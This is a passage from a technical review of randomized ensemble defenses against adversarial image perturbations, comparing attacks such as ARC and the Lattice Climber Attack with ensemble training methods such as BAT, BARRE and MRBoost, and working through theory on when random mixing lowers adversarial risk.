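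Dbouk and Shanbhag also compared averaging the losses with averaging the logits, and found little difference. They adapted the Carlini and Wagner attack to the ensemble in several ways, but these versions were no more successful. When the ensemble chose h₁ with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, ARC lowered accuracy by about 20 points more than the other attacks.

### Ensembles whose members have different weaknesses

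Averaging can fail even more badly when designers deliberately train the members to have different weaknesses. DVERGE, a training method from 2020, does this so that a perturbation made for one member won't work on the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three publicly available ResNet-20s trained with DVERGE and drew each with equal probability. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations made for another member but almost always wrong on perturbations made for itself.

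Adaptive PGD left this ensemble with 43.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained network. ARC lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 14.9%. Ensembles trained with two other diversity methods, ADP and TRS, were also less accurate under ARC than under adaptive PGD, and the difference was large for TRS.

Training that makes the members' gradients point in different directions can therefore raise measured accuracy without making the ensemble harder to attack. In the worked example, the two gradients partly cancel, so averaging is a poor guide even though each member is easy to fool separately.

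For comparison, Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained up to eight ResNet-20s independently, starting each from different random weights. ARC and adaptive PGD gave similar results for these ensembles. Accuracy rose as they added members, but by less than 3 points even with eight.

### A second attack on BAT

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also broke BAT that year, by changing what the attack averages. In an appendix to *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, the paper that introduced MRBoost, they point out that BAT's defender predicts with one randomly drawn network, whereas the original attack averaged the networks' logits. Logits have no fixed range, so a very confident network can dominate the average even if the defender rarely uses it.

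Suppose there are two classes and the defender draws h₁ 90% of the time. A perturbation makes h₁ wrong, with a score of −1, but leaves h₂ right, with a score of +20. The average score is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 20 = 1.1. Judged by this positive average, the ensemble is still right, although its expected accuracy has already fallen to 10%.

Zhang and colleagues instead convert each network's logits into probabilities before averaging. Their attack maximizes

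−log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(x + δ) ),

where pᵢ is the probability that network i assigns to the correct label. Since pᵢ is never above 1, no network can count for more than its probability of being drawn. In the example, h₁ assigns a probability of 0.27 to the correct label and h₂ almost 1, so the average is about 0.34.

They tested this on BAT with nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10:

| Test | BAT's accuracy, % |
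|---|---|
| No attack | 79.1 |
| Perturbations made for h₁ alone | 54.6 |
| Averaged logits | 60.7 |
| Averaged probabilities | 37.4 |

Adversarial training alone reached 45.1% accuracy under PGD with the same architecture, so BAT again did worse than the simpler defense. Perturbations made for h₁ alone again did more damage than the attack that averaged the logits.

Averaging probabilities is closer to what the defender does, but it can still misjudge the ensemble. In the earlier example with two linear classifiers, the average probability of the correct label is 0.508 after the harmless step (0, −1) and 0.537 after the step that fools the first member. An attack that minimizes this average would still choose the harmless step.

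### What ARC can miss

Consistency is a weak guarantee for a large ensemble. An attack that fools one of ten equally likely members is consistent even if another perturbation would fool nine. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, distinguish three levels of success at a given input:

- An effective attack lowers expected accuracy whenever that is possible. This is close to what Dbouk and Shanbhag call consistency.
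- A maximal attack fools a set of members that no allowed perturbation could enlarge by fooling one more member as well.
- An optimal attack fools members with the largest possible total probability.

Suppose an ensemble has four equally likely members. One perturbation fools the first three, another fools the first and fourth, and no perturbation fools either of these sets plus another member. An effective attack might fool only the second member, giving a measured accuracy of 75%. A maximal attack could fool only the first and fourth, giving 50%. Only the optimal attack is certain to find the perturbation that fools the first three and lowers accuracy to 25%.

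ARC is effective for linear classifiers with two classes, but it isn't maximal. Each step targets one member and only afterward checks the effect on the others. If the region where two members fail together is small, ARC can step over it, fooling first one member and then the other without ever fooling both at once. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues demonstrated this with two linear classifiers in a plane. They kept both boundaries at a fixed distance from the input and rotated one relative to the other. ARC found the better perturbation at some angles, and averaging did at others.

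Finding an optimal attack is intractable in general because the problem is NP-hard. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this for equally likely linear members by a reduction from the known hard problem of finding a point that satisfies as many linear inequalities in a given list as possible. Each inequality can represent the condition that a perturbation fools one member, so an efficient optimal attack would also solve the inequality problem.

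Their Lattice Climber Attack (LCA) aims for maximality instead. It keeps a pool of members that the current perturbation fools, and tries to enlarge it:

1. Take the members one at a time, usually starting with the most probable, and add the next one to the pool.
2. Starting from the current perturbation, run PGD to minimize the average reverse hinge loss over the pool only.
3. If the new perturbation fools everyone in the pool, keep it. Otherwise, remove the new member and return to the previous perturbation.

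In the two-classifier example, LCA first finds a perturbation that fools the first member. It then looks for one that fools both, finds none, and keeps the first. Expected accuracy falls to 50%, the lowest possible in this example. LCA uses the same loss as Perdomo and Singer. Applying that loss to both members from the start would have produced the harmless step, which LCA avoids by keeping the perturbation that already worked on one member.

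For binary linear classifiers, LCA is provably maximal if PGD runs for enough steps with a suitable step size. If PGD always finds a perturbation that fools the whole pool when one exists, no member that LCA rejected could be added to the final set. When the ensemble has only two members, taking the more probable one first also makes the attack optimal.

The version for neural networks has no such guarantee. It minimizes the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. It keeps a new perturbation only if it raises the ensemble's expected error, and then resets the pool to the members that the current perturbation fools.

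### Comparing the three attacks

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared LCA, ARC and averaged-loss PGD on randomly generated linear classifiers in 128 dimensions. LCA had the highest average success rate for every ensemble size and setting they tried. When all the boundaries were close to the input and at nearly the same distance, averaged-loss PGD also did very well with up to six members, while ARC's success rate fell sharply as the ensemble grew.

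They then attacked ensembles of neural networks on CIFAR-10. LCA ran for 50 iterations, ARC for up to 200, and the averaging attack for up to 500 with five random restarts. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of some of these ensembles when perturbations are limited to 0.03 and each ResNet-20 member is equally likely to be chosen. GAL is a training method that pushes the members' gradients apart, and BARRE is a 2023 method by Dbouk and Shanbhag for training randomized ensembles.

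| Training method and number of members | Averaged loss | ARC | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE, 3 | 39.2 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| ADP, 3 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| GAL, 8 | 3.9 | 11.7 | 15.9 |
| AT, 5 | 47.2 | 49.2 | 42.7 |
| DVERGE with AT, 5 | 42.2 | 44.6 | 39.9 |
| MRBoost, 5 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 41.5 |
| BARRE, 5 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 46.1 |

Averaging was again badly misleading for the DVERGE ensemble without adversarial training. But for most ensembles with adversarially trained members, ARC was slightly weaker than averaging. LCA was the strongest attack on all of them, and on average it lowered accuracy by 4.9 points more than ARC did. Evaluating these ensembles with ARC alone would therefore still have overstated their robustness, though by much less than adaptive PGD overstated BAT's.

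Averaging was the best attack on the ADP ensemble and on the eight-member GAL ensemble, where it beat LCA by 12 points. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest that ADP's members have similar gradients, so one direction works against all of them. They suggest that GAL's members have different gradients near the original image but share weaknesses farther away, which averaging can reach after enough steps.

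None of the three attacks is always the strongest, so a careful evaluator would run all three on every image and keep the perturbation that causes errors in the members with the largest total selection probability.

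## When mixing helps, and ensembles trained to meet the conditions

Randomized ensembles can still improve robustness, despite BAT's failure. After attacking BAT, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out in 2023 exactly when choosing randomly among fixed classifiers lowers adversarial risk. With two classifiers, it helps only if they are about equally robust and the attacker often can't fool both at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag then trained ensembles to meet these conditions and measured gains of about three to five percentage points over a single adversarially trained network.

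### Two classifiers and five kinds of input

With two fixed classifiers, each input falls into one of five cases, depending only on which classifiers the attacker can fool and whether a single perturbation can fool both. The defender draws f₁ with probability α₁ and f₂ with probability α₂, and p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the data in the five cases.

| What an allowed perturbation can do | Share of inputs | Attacker's best success rate | Example share |
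|---|---|---|---|
| Fool either classifier, but not both at once | p₁ | the larger of α₁ and α₂ | 0.20 |
| Fool both at once | p₂ | 1 | 0.20 |
| Fool only f₁ | p₃ | α₁ | 0.10 |
| Fool only f₂ | p₄ | α₂ | 0.15 |
| Fool neither | p₅ | 0 | 0.35 |

Inputs where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both are small games of matching pennies, since the attacker has to guess which classifier the defender will draw. Call them matching-penny inputs. The ensemble's adversarial risk is the weighted sum of the success rates:

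η(α) = p₁ · max(α₁, α₂) + p₂ + p₃α₁ + p₄α₂.

Used alone, f₁ has a risk of η₁ = p₁ + p₂ + p₃, and f₂ has a risk of η₂ = p₁ + p₂ + p₄. In the example these are 0.50 and 0.55.

Suppose the defender gradually shifts probability from f₂ to f₁. On the inputs where only one classifier is vulnerable, the risk changes at a steady rate of p₃ − p₄, which equals η₁ − η₂. On the matching-penny inputs, the risk falls at a rate of p₁ until the odds are even and then rises at the same rate, because the attacker always targets the more probable classifier. If p₁ is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂, the total risk is lowest at even odds:

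η(½, ½) = (η₁ + η₂ − p₁)/2.

If p₁ is no larger than that difference, the defender can't do better than always using the more robust classifier.

In the example, p₁ is 0.20 and the risks differ by only 0.05, so mixing helps. Drawing each classifier half the time gives a risk of 0.425. Drawing f₁ 60% of the time raises the risk to 0.44, even though f₁ is more robust, because the attacker then succeeds more often on the matching-penny inputs.

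The theorem makes no assumptions about the classifiers and covers any number of classes. It also gives a simple check on experiments, because the true risk of a mix of two classifiers can never have its only minimum at uneven odds such as 80 to 20. Pinot and colleagues chose those odds for BAT after a search, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's own copies of BAT did best at about 90 to 10 under adaptive PGD. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that an optimum at such odds is a reason to distrust the attack. The 2020 theorem behind BAT also uses uneven odds, but it assumes an attacker who is penalized for each perturbation.

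### More than two classifiers

With any three classifiers, at least one of ten sets of probabilities is optimal. The defender can use one classifier alone (three sets), two with equal odds (three sets), all three with equal odds (one set), or one half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time (three sets).

The last option, drawing one classifier half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, is best when those two share weaknesses that the first lacks. Suppose that on half the inputs, one perturbation fools f₁ and another fools both f₂ and f₃, but none fools all three. On the other half, the attacker can fool f₂ or f₃ but not both, and can't fool f₁. If the defender draws f₁ half the time, the attacker succeeds on 1/2 of attempts in the first group and 1/4 in the second, for a risk of 0.375. None of the other nine options has a risk below 0.5.

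For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag derive a general limit. Order the members from most to least robust, so that η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M. Then every choice of probabilities satisfies

min over k of (η_k / k) ≤ η(α) ≤ η_M.

The upper limit means that an ensemble is never less robust than its worst member. The lower limit comes from the defender's best case. If an ensemble has k equally likely members, the attacker can succeed at least 1/k of the time on any input where some member is vulnerable. The defender therefore does best when no perturbation fools two members and the members are vulnerable on the same inputs as far as possible. The attacker then succeeds 1/k of the time on a share η_k of the data.

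The limit is tight, meaning that some set of classifiers reaches it for any given risks, but it can be far below the members' own risks. With five members that each have a risk of 0.58, the limit is 0.58/5 = 0.116, which would allow a robust accuracy of 88.4%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag use the same formula to derive a rule of thumb for adding members. The risk of member m + 1 should be at most 1 + 1/m times that of member m, because otherwise η_{m+1}/(m + 1) will be higher than η_m/m. The second member may therefore have up to twice the risk of the first, but the fifth may have at most 25% more risk than the fourth.

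### An arithmetic limit on BAT

In Dbouk and Shanbhag's copies of BAT, direct attacks on the second network, h₂, always succeeded. If the same is true of the original h₂, the published numbers are enough to calculate an upper limit on BAT's accuracy without running a new attack.

The adversarially trained network in the original CIFAR-10 comparison had an accuracy of 42% under attack, for a risk of 0.58. Suppose it serves as h₁. On 58% of the images, the attacker can fool at least h₁, which the defender draws with probability 0.8. On the other 42%, the attacker can still fool h₂, which the defender draws with probability 0.2. The risk is therefore at least

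0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548.

BAT's accuracy can then be at most 45.2%, well below the 55% that Pinot and colleagues reported.

The ensemble that scored 55% used a more robust h₁, with 46% accuracy, which raises the limit to 47.6%. With the h₁ that had 42% accuracy, BAT scored 52%. Both reported scores are about seven points higher than is possible if h₂ is vulnerable everywhere. The limits themselves favor BAT, because they assume that no perturbation fools both networks and that the original attack found every weakness in h₁.

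No choice of odds could have given BAT an accuracy of 55%. If h₂ is vulnerable everywhere, the risk is at least the smaller of η₁ and 1/2. Both versions of h₁ had a risk above 0.5, so BAT's accuracy could be at most 50%. For mixing to help when h₁ has a risk of 0.58, matching-penny inputs must make up more than 42% of the data, or almost three quarters of the images on which h₁ is vulnerable. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the odds in their 2022 tests with ARC, always using h₁ gave the highest accuracy, as the theorem predicts when there are too few matching-penny inputs.

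Dbouk and Shanbhag also argue that BAT has too few members. If every network except the first is vulnerable everywhere, the general limit becomes the smaller of η₁ and 1/M, so an ensemble needs more than 1/η₁ members to improve on the first. This rules out a two-member BAT only if η₁ is at most 0.5. Their ResNet-18, for example, meets that condition with a risk of about 0.48 under PGD, but the original networks, with risks of 0.54 and 0.58, do not. For the original networks, the argument has to depend on the share of matching-penny inputs.

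### The matching penny gap

In 2023, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extended the two-member condition to mixtures of any number of classifiers, including infinitely many. They define the matching penny gap at an input as the total probability of all members that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest total probability of members that one perturbation can fool together. With two members, the gap is the smaller of their probabilities at a matching-penny input and zero elsewhere.

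The gap measures exactly how much a mixture gains over the average of its members:

risk of the mixture = average risk of the members − expected gap.

The proof follows from what each quantity measures. An attacker who could see the draw would fool every vulnerable member, so the first quantity, averaged over the data, is the members' average risk. An attacker who can't see it must choose the single perturbation that works best against the mixture, so the second quantity, averaged over the data, is the mixture's risk. In the three-point example from Meunier and colleagues, both classifiers have a risk of 1. The gap is 1/2 at the points at 0, which are half the data, so the expected gap is 1/4 and the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

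Mixing therefore beats the best member if and only if the expected gap exceeds the difference between the average risk and the best member's risk. With two members and even odds, the expected gap is p₁/2 and the difference is |η₁ − η₂|/2, which gives Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition.

A mixture can also be more robust than classifiers outside it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct an example with four points in a plane, one of which carries half the weight. No straight boundary achieves a risk below 1/3, and two different boundaries achieve exactly 1/3. Choosing between those two with equal probability lowers the risk to 1/4.

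They also show how large and how small the gap can be. In the example with the largest gap, the data consist of a single point, and the defender has infinitely many linear classifiers, each with its boundary exactly ε from the point in a different direction. The attacker can reach any one boundary by moving straight toward it, so every classifier has a risk of 1. But that move reaches no other boundary. If the defender picks the direction at random, the attacker has no chance of guessing it, so the mixture's risk is 0 and the gap is 1.

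This perfect defense is fragile. With only M of these classifiers, each equally likely to be chosen, the risk is 1/M, the lowest that Dbouk and Shanbhag's limit allows. In a plane, if the attacker could move the input 1% farther, one move would fool about 4.5% of the classifiers instead of a single one.

The gap is always zero for classifiers with parallel boundaries, so mixing them gives no gain. Suppose each classifier labels a point on a line positive if it lies within a distance r of 0, and r differs between classifiers. If the attacker can move a negative point into the narrowest classifier's positive region, the same move fools all the others.

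### Why shared weaknesses keep the gap small

Neural networks trained on the same task tend to share weaknesses, and a perturbation made for one often fools another. The gap is zero wherever such a perturbation fools both members of a pair. Dbouk and Shanbhag say this is why it is very difficult to make the share of matching-penny inputs large compared with the members' own risks.

Several training methods therefore try to make ensemble members fail in different ways. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues expect this to raise the matching penny gap, and suggest that future methods optimize the gap directly. But the gap depends on whether any shared perturbation exists, which is a stricter test than whether perturbations transfer.

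The DVERGE ensembles show how much these two properties can differ. In the 2022 tests, attacks rarely transferred between members, but direct attacks almost always succeeded, so the members' average risk was close to 1. When the average risk is that high, the ensemble's accuracy comes almost entirely from its matching penny gap. In 2025, the Lattice Climber Attack (LCA) lowered the accuracy of a three-member DVERGE ensemble to 1.9%, so its gap was at most about two points. On at least 94% of the images, a single perturbation fooled all three networks.

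Good members therefore need to be robust on their own and hard to fool at the same time as each other. Adversarial training addresses the first requirement, and BARRE is designed to add the second.

### How BARRE trains an ensemble

BARRE starts with one adversarially trained network and then adds members one at a time. The procedure for each new member is:

1. Copy the weights of the previous member, add the copy to the ensemble, and give all members equal probabilities.
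2. Attack each batch of training images with the whole ensemble as the target, including the new member.
3. Train only the new member on the perturbed images, and leave the earlier ones unchanged.
4. Every ten passes through the data, recompute the probabilities.

BARRE differs from BAT mainly in step 2, where it includes the new member in the attack. This keeps the new member's own risk from rising to 1 as h₂'s did. The member also learns to resist perturbations that would work on the whole ensemble, which should increase the number of matching-penny inputs.

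To find the probabilities, the defender attacks the current ensemble on the training images and records how often each member fails. It subtracts a small multiple of each member's error rate from that member's probability, then adjusts the results to make them valid probabilities again. Because the risk is a convex function of the probabilities, repeating this with exact attacks eventually finds the optimum. But the guarantee improves only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and BARRE uses ten. For ensembles of up to three members, BARRE tries the short list of candidates instead.

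During training, each attack has to run every member trained so far, so a five-member ensemble needs roughly 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 times the attack computation of one adversarially trained network, plus the rounds needed to set the probabilities.

BARRE trains with adaptive PGD and saves ARC for the final test, even though ARC is the stronger attack. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained an ensemble of two ResNet-20s with ARC instead, it became more accurate on unaltered images but much more vulnerable to attack. It resisted attacks well on the training images, so they suspect that ARC's perturbations don't generalize to new images.

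### BARRE's results under ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with two other ways to get members for a randomized ensemble. The first trains networks adversarially and independently, from different random starting weights. The second takes the members of an MRBoost voting ensemble and draws one at random instead. All the ensembles had the same adversarially trained first network. The table gives percent accuracy under ARC at the usual limit of 8/255. The ResNet-18 ensembles have four members and the others have five.

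| | One network | Independent training | MRBoost members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 42.0 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 21.0 | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 |

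BARRE was the most robust in every row, and it was slightly more accurate on unaltered images than a single network. But independent training accounted for most of the improvement in robustness on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-20, it added 3.8 points, and BARRE added another 1.6. For MobileNetV1, BARRE added only 0.3 points beyond independent training.

The matching penny identity helps explain the ResNet-20 results. In terms of accuracy, it means that an ensemble's accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies plus the expected gap. Dbouk and Shanbhag also measured each member separately with ARC, so the gap can be calculated.

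| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Average member, % | Gap, points | Ensemble, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 42.1 | 3.7 | 45.8 |
| MRBoost members | 39.6 | 7.1 | 46.7 |
| BARRE | 39.8 | 7.5 | 47.4 |

(The last row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) BARRE doubles the gap compared with independent training, but its later members are weaker. The fifth scores only 37.0% alone, so BARRE loses more than two points of average accuracy, and its net gain is less than half of the extra gap.

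Given the risks of BARRE's five ResNet-20s, the general limit permits up to 87.4% accuracy under attack, although the ensemble's 76.3% accuracy on unaltered images sets a lower ceiling. Dbouk and Shanbhag take the gap between the 87.4% limit and the measured 47.4% as a sign that there is much room for improvement. The gap could equally mean that networks trained on the same data cannot reach the limit, which assumes they share no weaknesses.

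The measured gap also depends on the attack, and looks too large if ARC misses a perturbation that fools several members at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag reduced this problem by making ARC go through the members in random order, which lowered accuracy by about one more percentage point when the members were equally likely to be chosen. For the ResNet-20 BARRE ensemble, accuracy was 49.8% under adaptive PGD, 48.1% under ordinary ARC and 47.4% under the random-order version.

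In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used LCA to attack five-member ResNet-20 ensembles and found more shared weaknesses. The attack lowered the independently trained ensemble's accuracy to 42.7%, close to the 42.0% for a single ResNet-20 under ARC in the 2023 tests. The comparison is rough because the two papers used slightly different perturbation limits, but it suggests that little of the gain from independent training may be real. Training against the whole ensemble does seem to help, since BARRE's lead over independent training grew from 0.7 points under ARC to 3.4 under LCA.

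### Compared with a vote or a larger network

MRBoost trains its members to classify images by vote. It focuses on the margin, which is the correct label's share of the vote minus the largest share for any wrong label. Zhang and colleagues set up a zero-sum game in which an adversary looks for the training image and perturbation with the smallest margin, and the learner chooses members and weights to make that margin as large as possible. They prove that such an ensemble can label every perturbed training image correctly if, for each way the adversary could weight the perturbed images, some available classifier does slightly better than random guessing. No method can guarantee this under a weaker condition.

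Voting can turn many weak members into a strong classifier because the correct label only needs to get the most votes under each perturbation. When one member is drawn at random instead, every mistake by a member lowers the expected accuracy in proportion to that member's probability, so weak members can't combine into a strong classifier. This may explain why MRBoost's members sometimes work poorly with random draws. Its fifth MobileNetV1 on CIFAR-10 scored only 33.4% alone, and the method for choosing probabilities gave it a probability of zero.

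A random draw makes up for this by using less computation per image. The table compares four-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 with single adversarially trained networks. Computation is in millions of arithmetic operations per image, and the last column shows accuracy under ARC.

| | Computation | No attack, % | ARC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-20 | 81 | 73.2 | 42.0 |
| Four ResNet-20s, BARRE | 81 | 76.0 | 46.4 |
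| Four ResNet-20s, MRBoost vote | 324 | 77.0 | 46.3 |
| One MobileNetV1 | 312 | 79.0 | 46.2 |
| Four MobileNetV1s, BARRE | 312 | 79.5 | 49.4 |
| Four MobileNetV1s, MRBoost vote | 1,200 | 80.1 | 49.4 |
| One ResNet-18 | 1,100 | 81.0 | 48.7 |
| Four ResNet-18s, BARRE | 1,100 | 83.5 | 52.1 |
| Four ResNet-18s, MRBoost vote | 4,400 | 85.1 | 52.2 |

BARRE matched the vote's accuracy under the ARC attack with a quarter of the computation, though the vote was 0.6 to 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images. With two or three members, the vote was also 0.2 to 0.7 points more robust.

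The obvious alternative to a voting ensemble is one larger network that uses the same amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues report that MRBoost outperforms large models trained as a whole. Dbouk and Shanbhag argue instead that larger adversarially trained networks match MRBoost's robustness for the same computation, which would make it obsolete for anyone who wants both robustness and efficiency. Their measurements mostly support this claim. A single MobileNetV1 needs slightly less computation than a vote of four ResNet-20s, matches its robustness to within 0.1 points, and is two points more accurate on unaltered images. A single ResNet-18 is 0.7 points less accurate than a vote of four MobileNetV1s under attack but 0.8 points more accurate on unaltered images.

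BARRE does better when its ensembles are compared with a single larger network. Four ResNet-20s trained with BARRE were about as robust as one MobileNetV1 and used about a quarter of the computation per image. Four MobileNetV1s were 0.7 points more robust than one ResNet-18 and used less than a third of the computation. The larger single networks were still more accurate on unaltered images, by 3.0 and 1.5 points respectively.

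These comparisons favor BARRE if ARC is weaker against a random ensemble than against a single network or a vote, each of which is one fixed function. Suppose a stronger attack lowered the score of BARRE's four ResNet-20s by 3.8 points, as LCA did for its five-member ensemble, and left the other figures unchanged. BARRE would then lead a single ResNet-20 by less than one point and trail the vote by almost four. A fair comparison would use the strongest available attack on each type of defense.

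### Ensembles proposed since 2023

Newer randomized ensembles have no common benchmark. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that RobustBench excludes defenses with random outputs because randomness often just makes gradient attacks harder. Designers therefore choose their own tests, and some have chosen attacks that can't measure adversarial risk in the usual sense.

*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) tests a defense that draws at random from four vision transformers relying on secret keys. Under the AutoAttack suite, the ensemble without the random draw resisted the gradient attacks but not Square, which doesn't use gradients. With the random draw, accuracy stayed high under the whole suite.

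The ensembles with image-cleaning front ends that Boytsov and colleagues built showed a similar pattern. They scored well under AutoAttack, but their accuracy fell to a few percent under an adaptive attack when the members had only ordinary training. Surviving both kinds of attack in the suite is therefore weak evidence that the members are hard to fool together.

A follow-up, *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024), assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, the pre-trained models, the training data and how the key-based defense works, but not the keys. It also tests what happens when some keys leak, by attacking a four-member ensemble using AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss. Accuracy stayed high with zero or one leaked key. An encrypted model with a single key would lose much of its accuracy after one leak, so having several members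 helps here.

But under the usual threat model for a randomized ensemble, the attacker has every member, which here means all four keys. An attacker with one key has to rely on perturbations for that member also fooling the other three. A test with one key therefore measures how well attacks transfer, and the DVERGE results show that poor transfer can occur even when the gap is close to zero.

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, June 2026) proposed RESSAP, a method for tasks such as fraud detection. RESSAP ranks the input's features by how much an existing classifier relies on them, how stable the classifier's accuracy is when noise alters them, and the sum of both. It then trains a set of new classifiers on noisy data, each using a different selection of highly ranked features. For each input, it picks about a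 third of these classifiers at random and adds up their class probabilities to produce its answer.

The attack in this case was multi-line search, which relies only on the classifier's predicted labels. It sends altered inputs to the classifier and uses binary search along several directions to find the decision boundary. The data were 600 synthetic points with ten features, and the baseline was an ordinary support vector machine (SVM).

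| | Accuracy without attack, % | Attack success, % | Needed more queries than the SVM, % of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 94.2 | 100 | – |
| RESSAP | 96.5 | 32.5 | 78.1 |
| RESSAP without random selection | 96.5 | 35.6 | 65.5 |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7 | 51.5 | 61.4 |
| RESSAP without added noise | 97.2 | 36.8 | 68.3 |

RESSAP reduced the attack's success by two thirds, but the random choice accounts for only about three percentage points of that. The random choice had a larger effect on the number of queries. Binary search relies on consistent answers, and a changing committee may give the same input different labels near the boundary, so this effect probably comes as much from disrupting the search as from a lack of harmful perturbations.

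An attacker who knew the trained classifiers would have an easier task, because ten classifiers form only 120 possible committees of three, few enough to compute the expected accuracy under any perturbation exactly. The members also overlap by design, since selections based on the same ranking all include its top features. Changing those features could affect many members at once, which would keep the matching penny gap small.

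Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not reflect real applications and that they haven't compared RESSAP with other robust designs. They cite the 2020 BAT paper among earlier work on randomized defenses, but not the attacks that broke BAT two years later.

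## Whether a deterministic classifier can do as well

In 2023 Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that for every randomized two-class classifier, some deterministic one is at least as robust. If the randomized classifier is an ensemble, the deterministic one can be built from the same members with a suitable voting rule. This doesn't hold for three or more classes, where researchers have constructed data on which the best randomized classifier is right half the time under attack and the best deterministic one is almost never right. On two standard image datasets, though, the available estimates indicate that any such difference is very small at the usual perturbation limits.

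### Three members and three voting rules

A randomized ensemble might have three equally likely members that each label an input positive or negative. A deterministic classifier can run all three and count the positive labels. It can then return "positive" if any member does, if a majority do, or only if all do.

Suppose an input's correct label is positive. The table shows how the random draw and the three rules perform, depending on how many members the attacker can fool with a single perturbation.

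| Members fooled at once | Error of the draw | "All" | "Majority" | "Any" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | right | right |
| 1 | 1/3 | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | 2/3 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3 | 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

In every row, the share of rules that fail equals the error of the draw. For a negative input, "any" and "all" trade places and the count stays the same. Averaging over the data gives

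risk of the mixture = ( risk of "any" + risk of "majority" + risk of "all" ) / 3.

An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so at least one of the three rules is at least as robust as the mixture.

The general theorem replaces the count with a threshold. Write h(x) for the total probability of the members that answer "positive", and let h_α be the deterministic classifier that answers "positive" whenever h(x) is greater than α. Then

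risk(h) = ∫₀¹ risk(h_α) dα.

With three equal members, thresholds from 0 up to 1/3 give the "any" rule, those from 1/3 up to 2/3 give "majority", and those from 2/3 up to 1 give "all". The equation is exact when h takes finitely many values, as in a randomized ensemble, or varies continuously with x. In other cases the mixture's risk may exceed the average, which strengthens the conclusion.

The three-point example from Meunier and colleagues provides a check. Its mixture has two equally likely members, so the only rules are "any" and "all". Under attack, the "any" rule is wrong on every point, so its risk is 1. No point gets a positive label from both members, so the "all" rule always outputs −1 and has a risk of 1/2. The average of the two risks is 3/4, which matches the risk that Meunier and colleagues found for the mixture.

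The theorem doesn't imply that an ordinary majority vote can replace the random draw. Suppose the classes are equally common and the attacker can fool exactly two of three members on every input. The mixture then has a risk of 2/3 and the majority vote a risk of 1. The "any" and "all" rules each have a risk of 1/2. If the attacker can fool only one member at a time, the majority vote has a risk of 0 and is the best of the three rules. A defender therefore has to estimate the risk of each rule, and estimating it with a weak attack could lead to the wrong choice.

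Unequal odds change the rules and their weights. In a two-class version of BAT, where the defender draws h₁ with probability 0.8 and h₂ with probability 0.2, thresholds below 0.2 give "any", thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 give h₁ alone, and higher ones give "all". The mixture's risk is 0.2 times the risk of "any", plus 0.6 times that of h₁, plus 0.2 times that of "all". An ensemble of M members has M such rules if the odds are equal and can have up to about 2^M if they aren't. (The real BAT had ten or 100 classes, so the theorem doesn't cover it.)

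The same argument applies to a classifier that adds random noise to its input. Its deterministic substitute labels an input positive if the noisy classifier would do so with probability above α. With α = 1/2, this is randomized smoothing, a well-known method for provable robustness. For a neural network, the defender can only estimate this probability by running the network on many noisy copies of the input, so the substitute takes far more computation than a single noisy run.

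### What the substitute costs

A threshold rule may not belong to the class of classifiers that the defender started with. The previous section described four points in a plane on which no straight boundary has a risk below 1/3, while an even mix of two lines has a risk of 1/4. The "all" rule for these two lines labels a point positive only in the wedge where both lines label it positive, so its boundary is not straight. The coordinates that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give imply that this rule is robust at all four points, so its risk is 0, which is lower than the mixture's. The "any" rule has a risk of 1/2, and the risks of the two rules average to 1/4, as the theorem requires.

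Whether mixing can help at all with two classes therefore depends on what shapes the defender's classifiers can have. If A, B and C are the regions that three members label positive, the majority rule's region is

(A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C) ∪ (B ∩ C).

Every threshold rule is a union of intersections in this way. If a class of decision regions is closed under union and intersection, meaning that the union or intersection of any two regions in the class is also in the class, then it contains all the threshold rules. So no randomized ensemble drawn from such a class can beat the best single classifiers in it.

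The class of all possible decision regions is closed. A family with parallel boundaries is also closed because its regions are nested, so the union of any two is the larger one and the intersection is the smaller. The family of all straight-line boundaries isn't closed, as the wedge shows. Networks of a fixed size probably aren't either, because a network that reproduces the "all" rule for two others may have to be about as large as both together.

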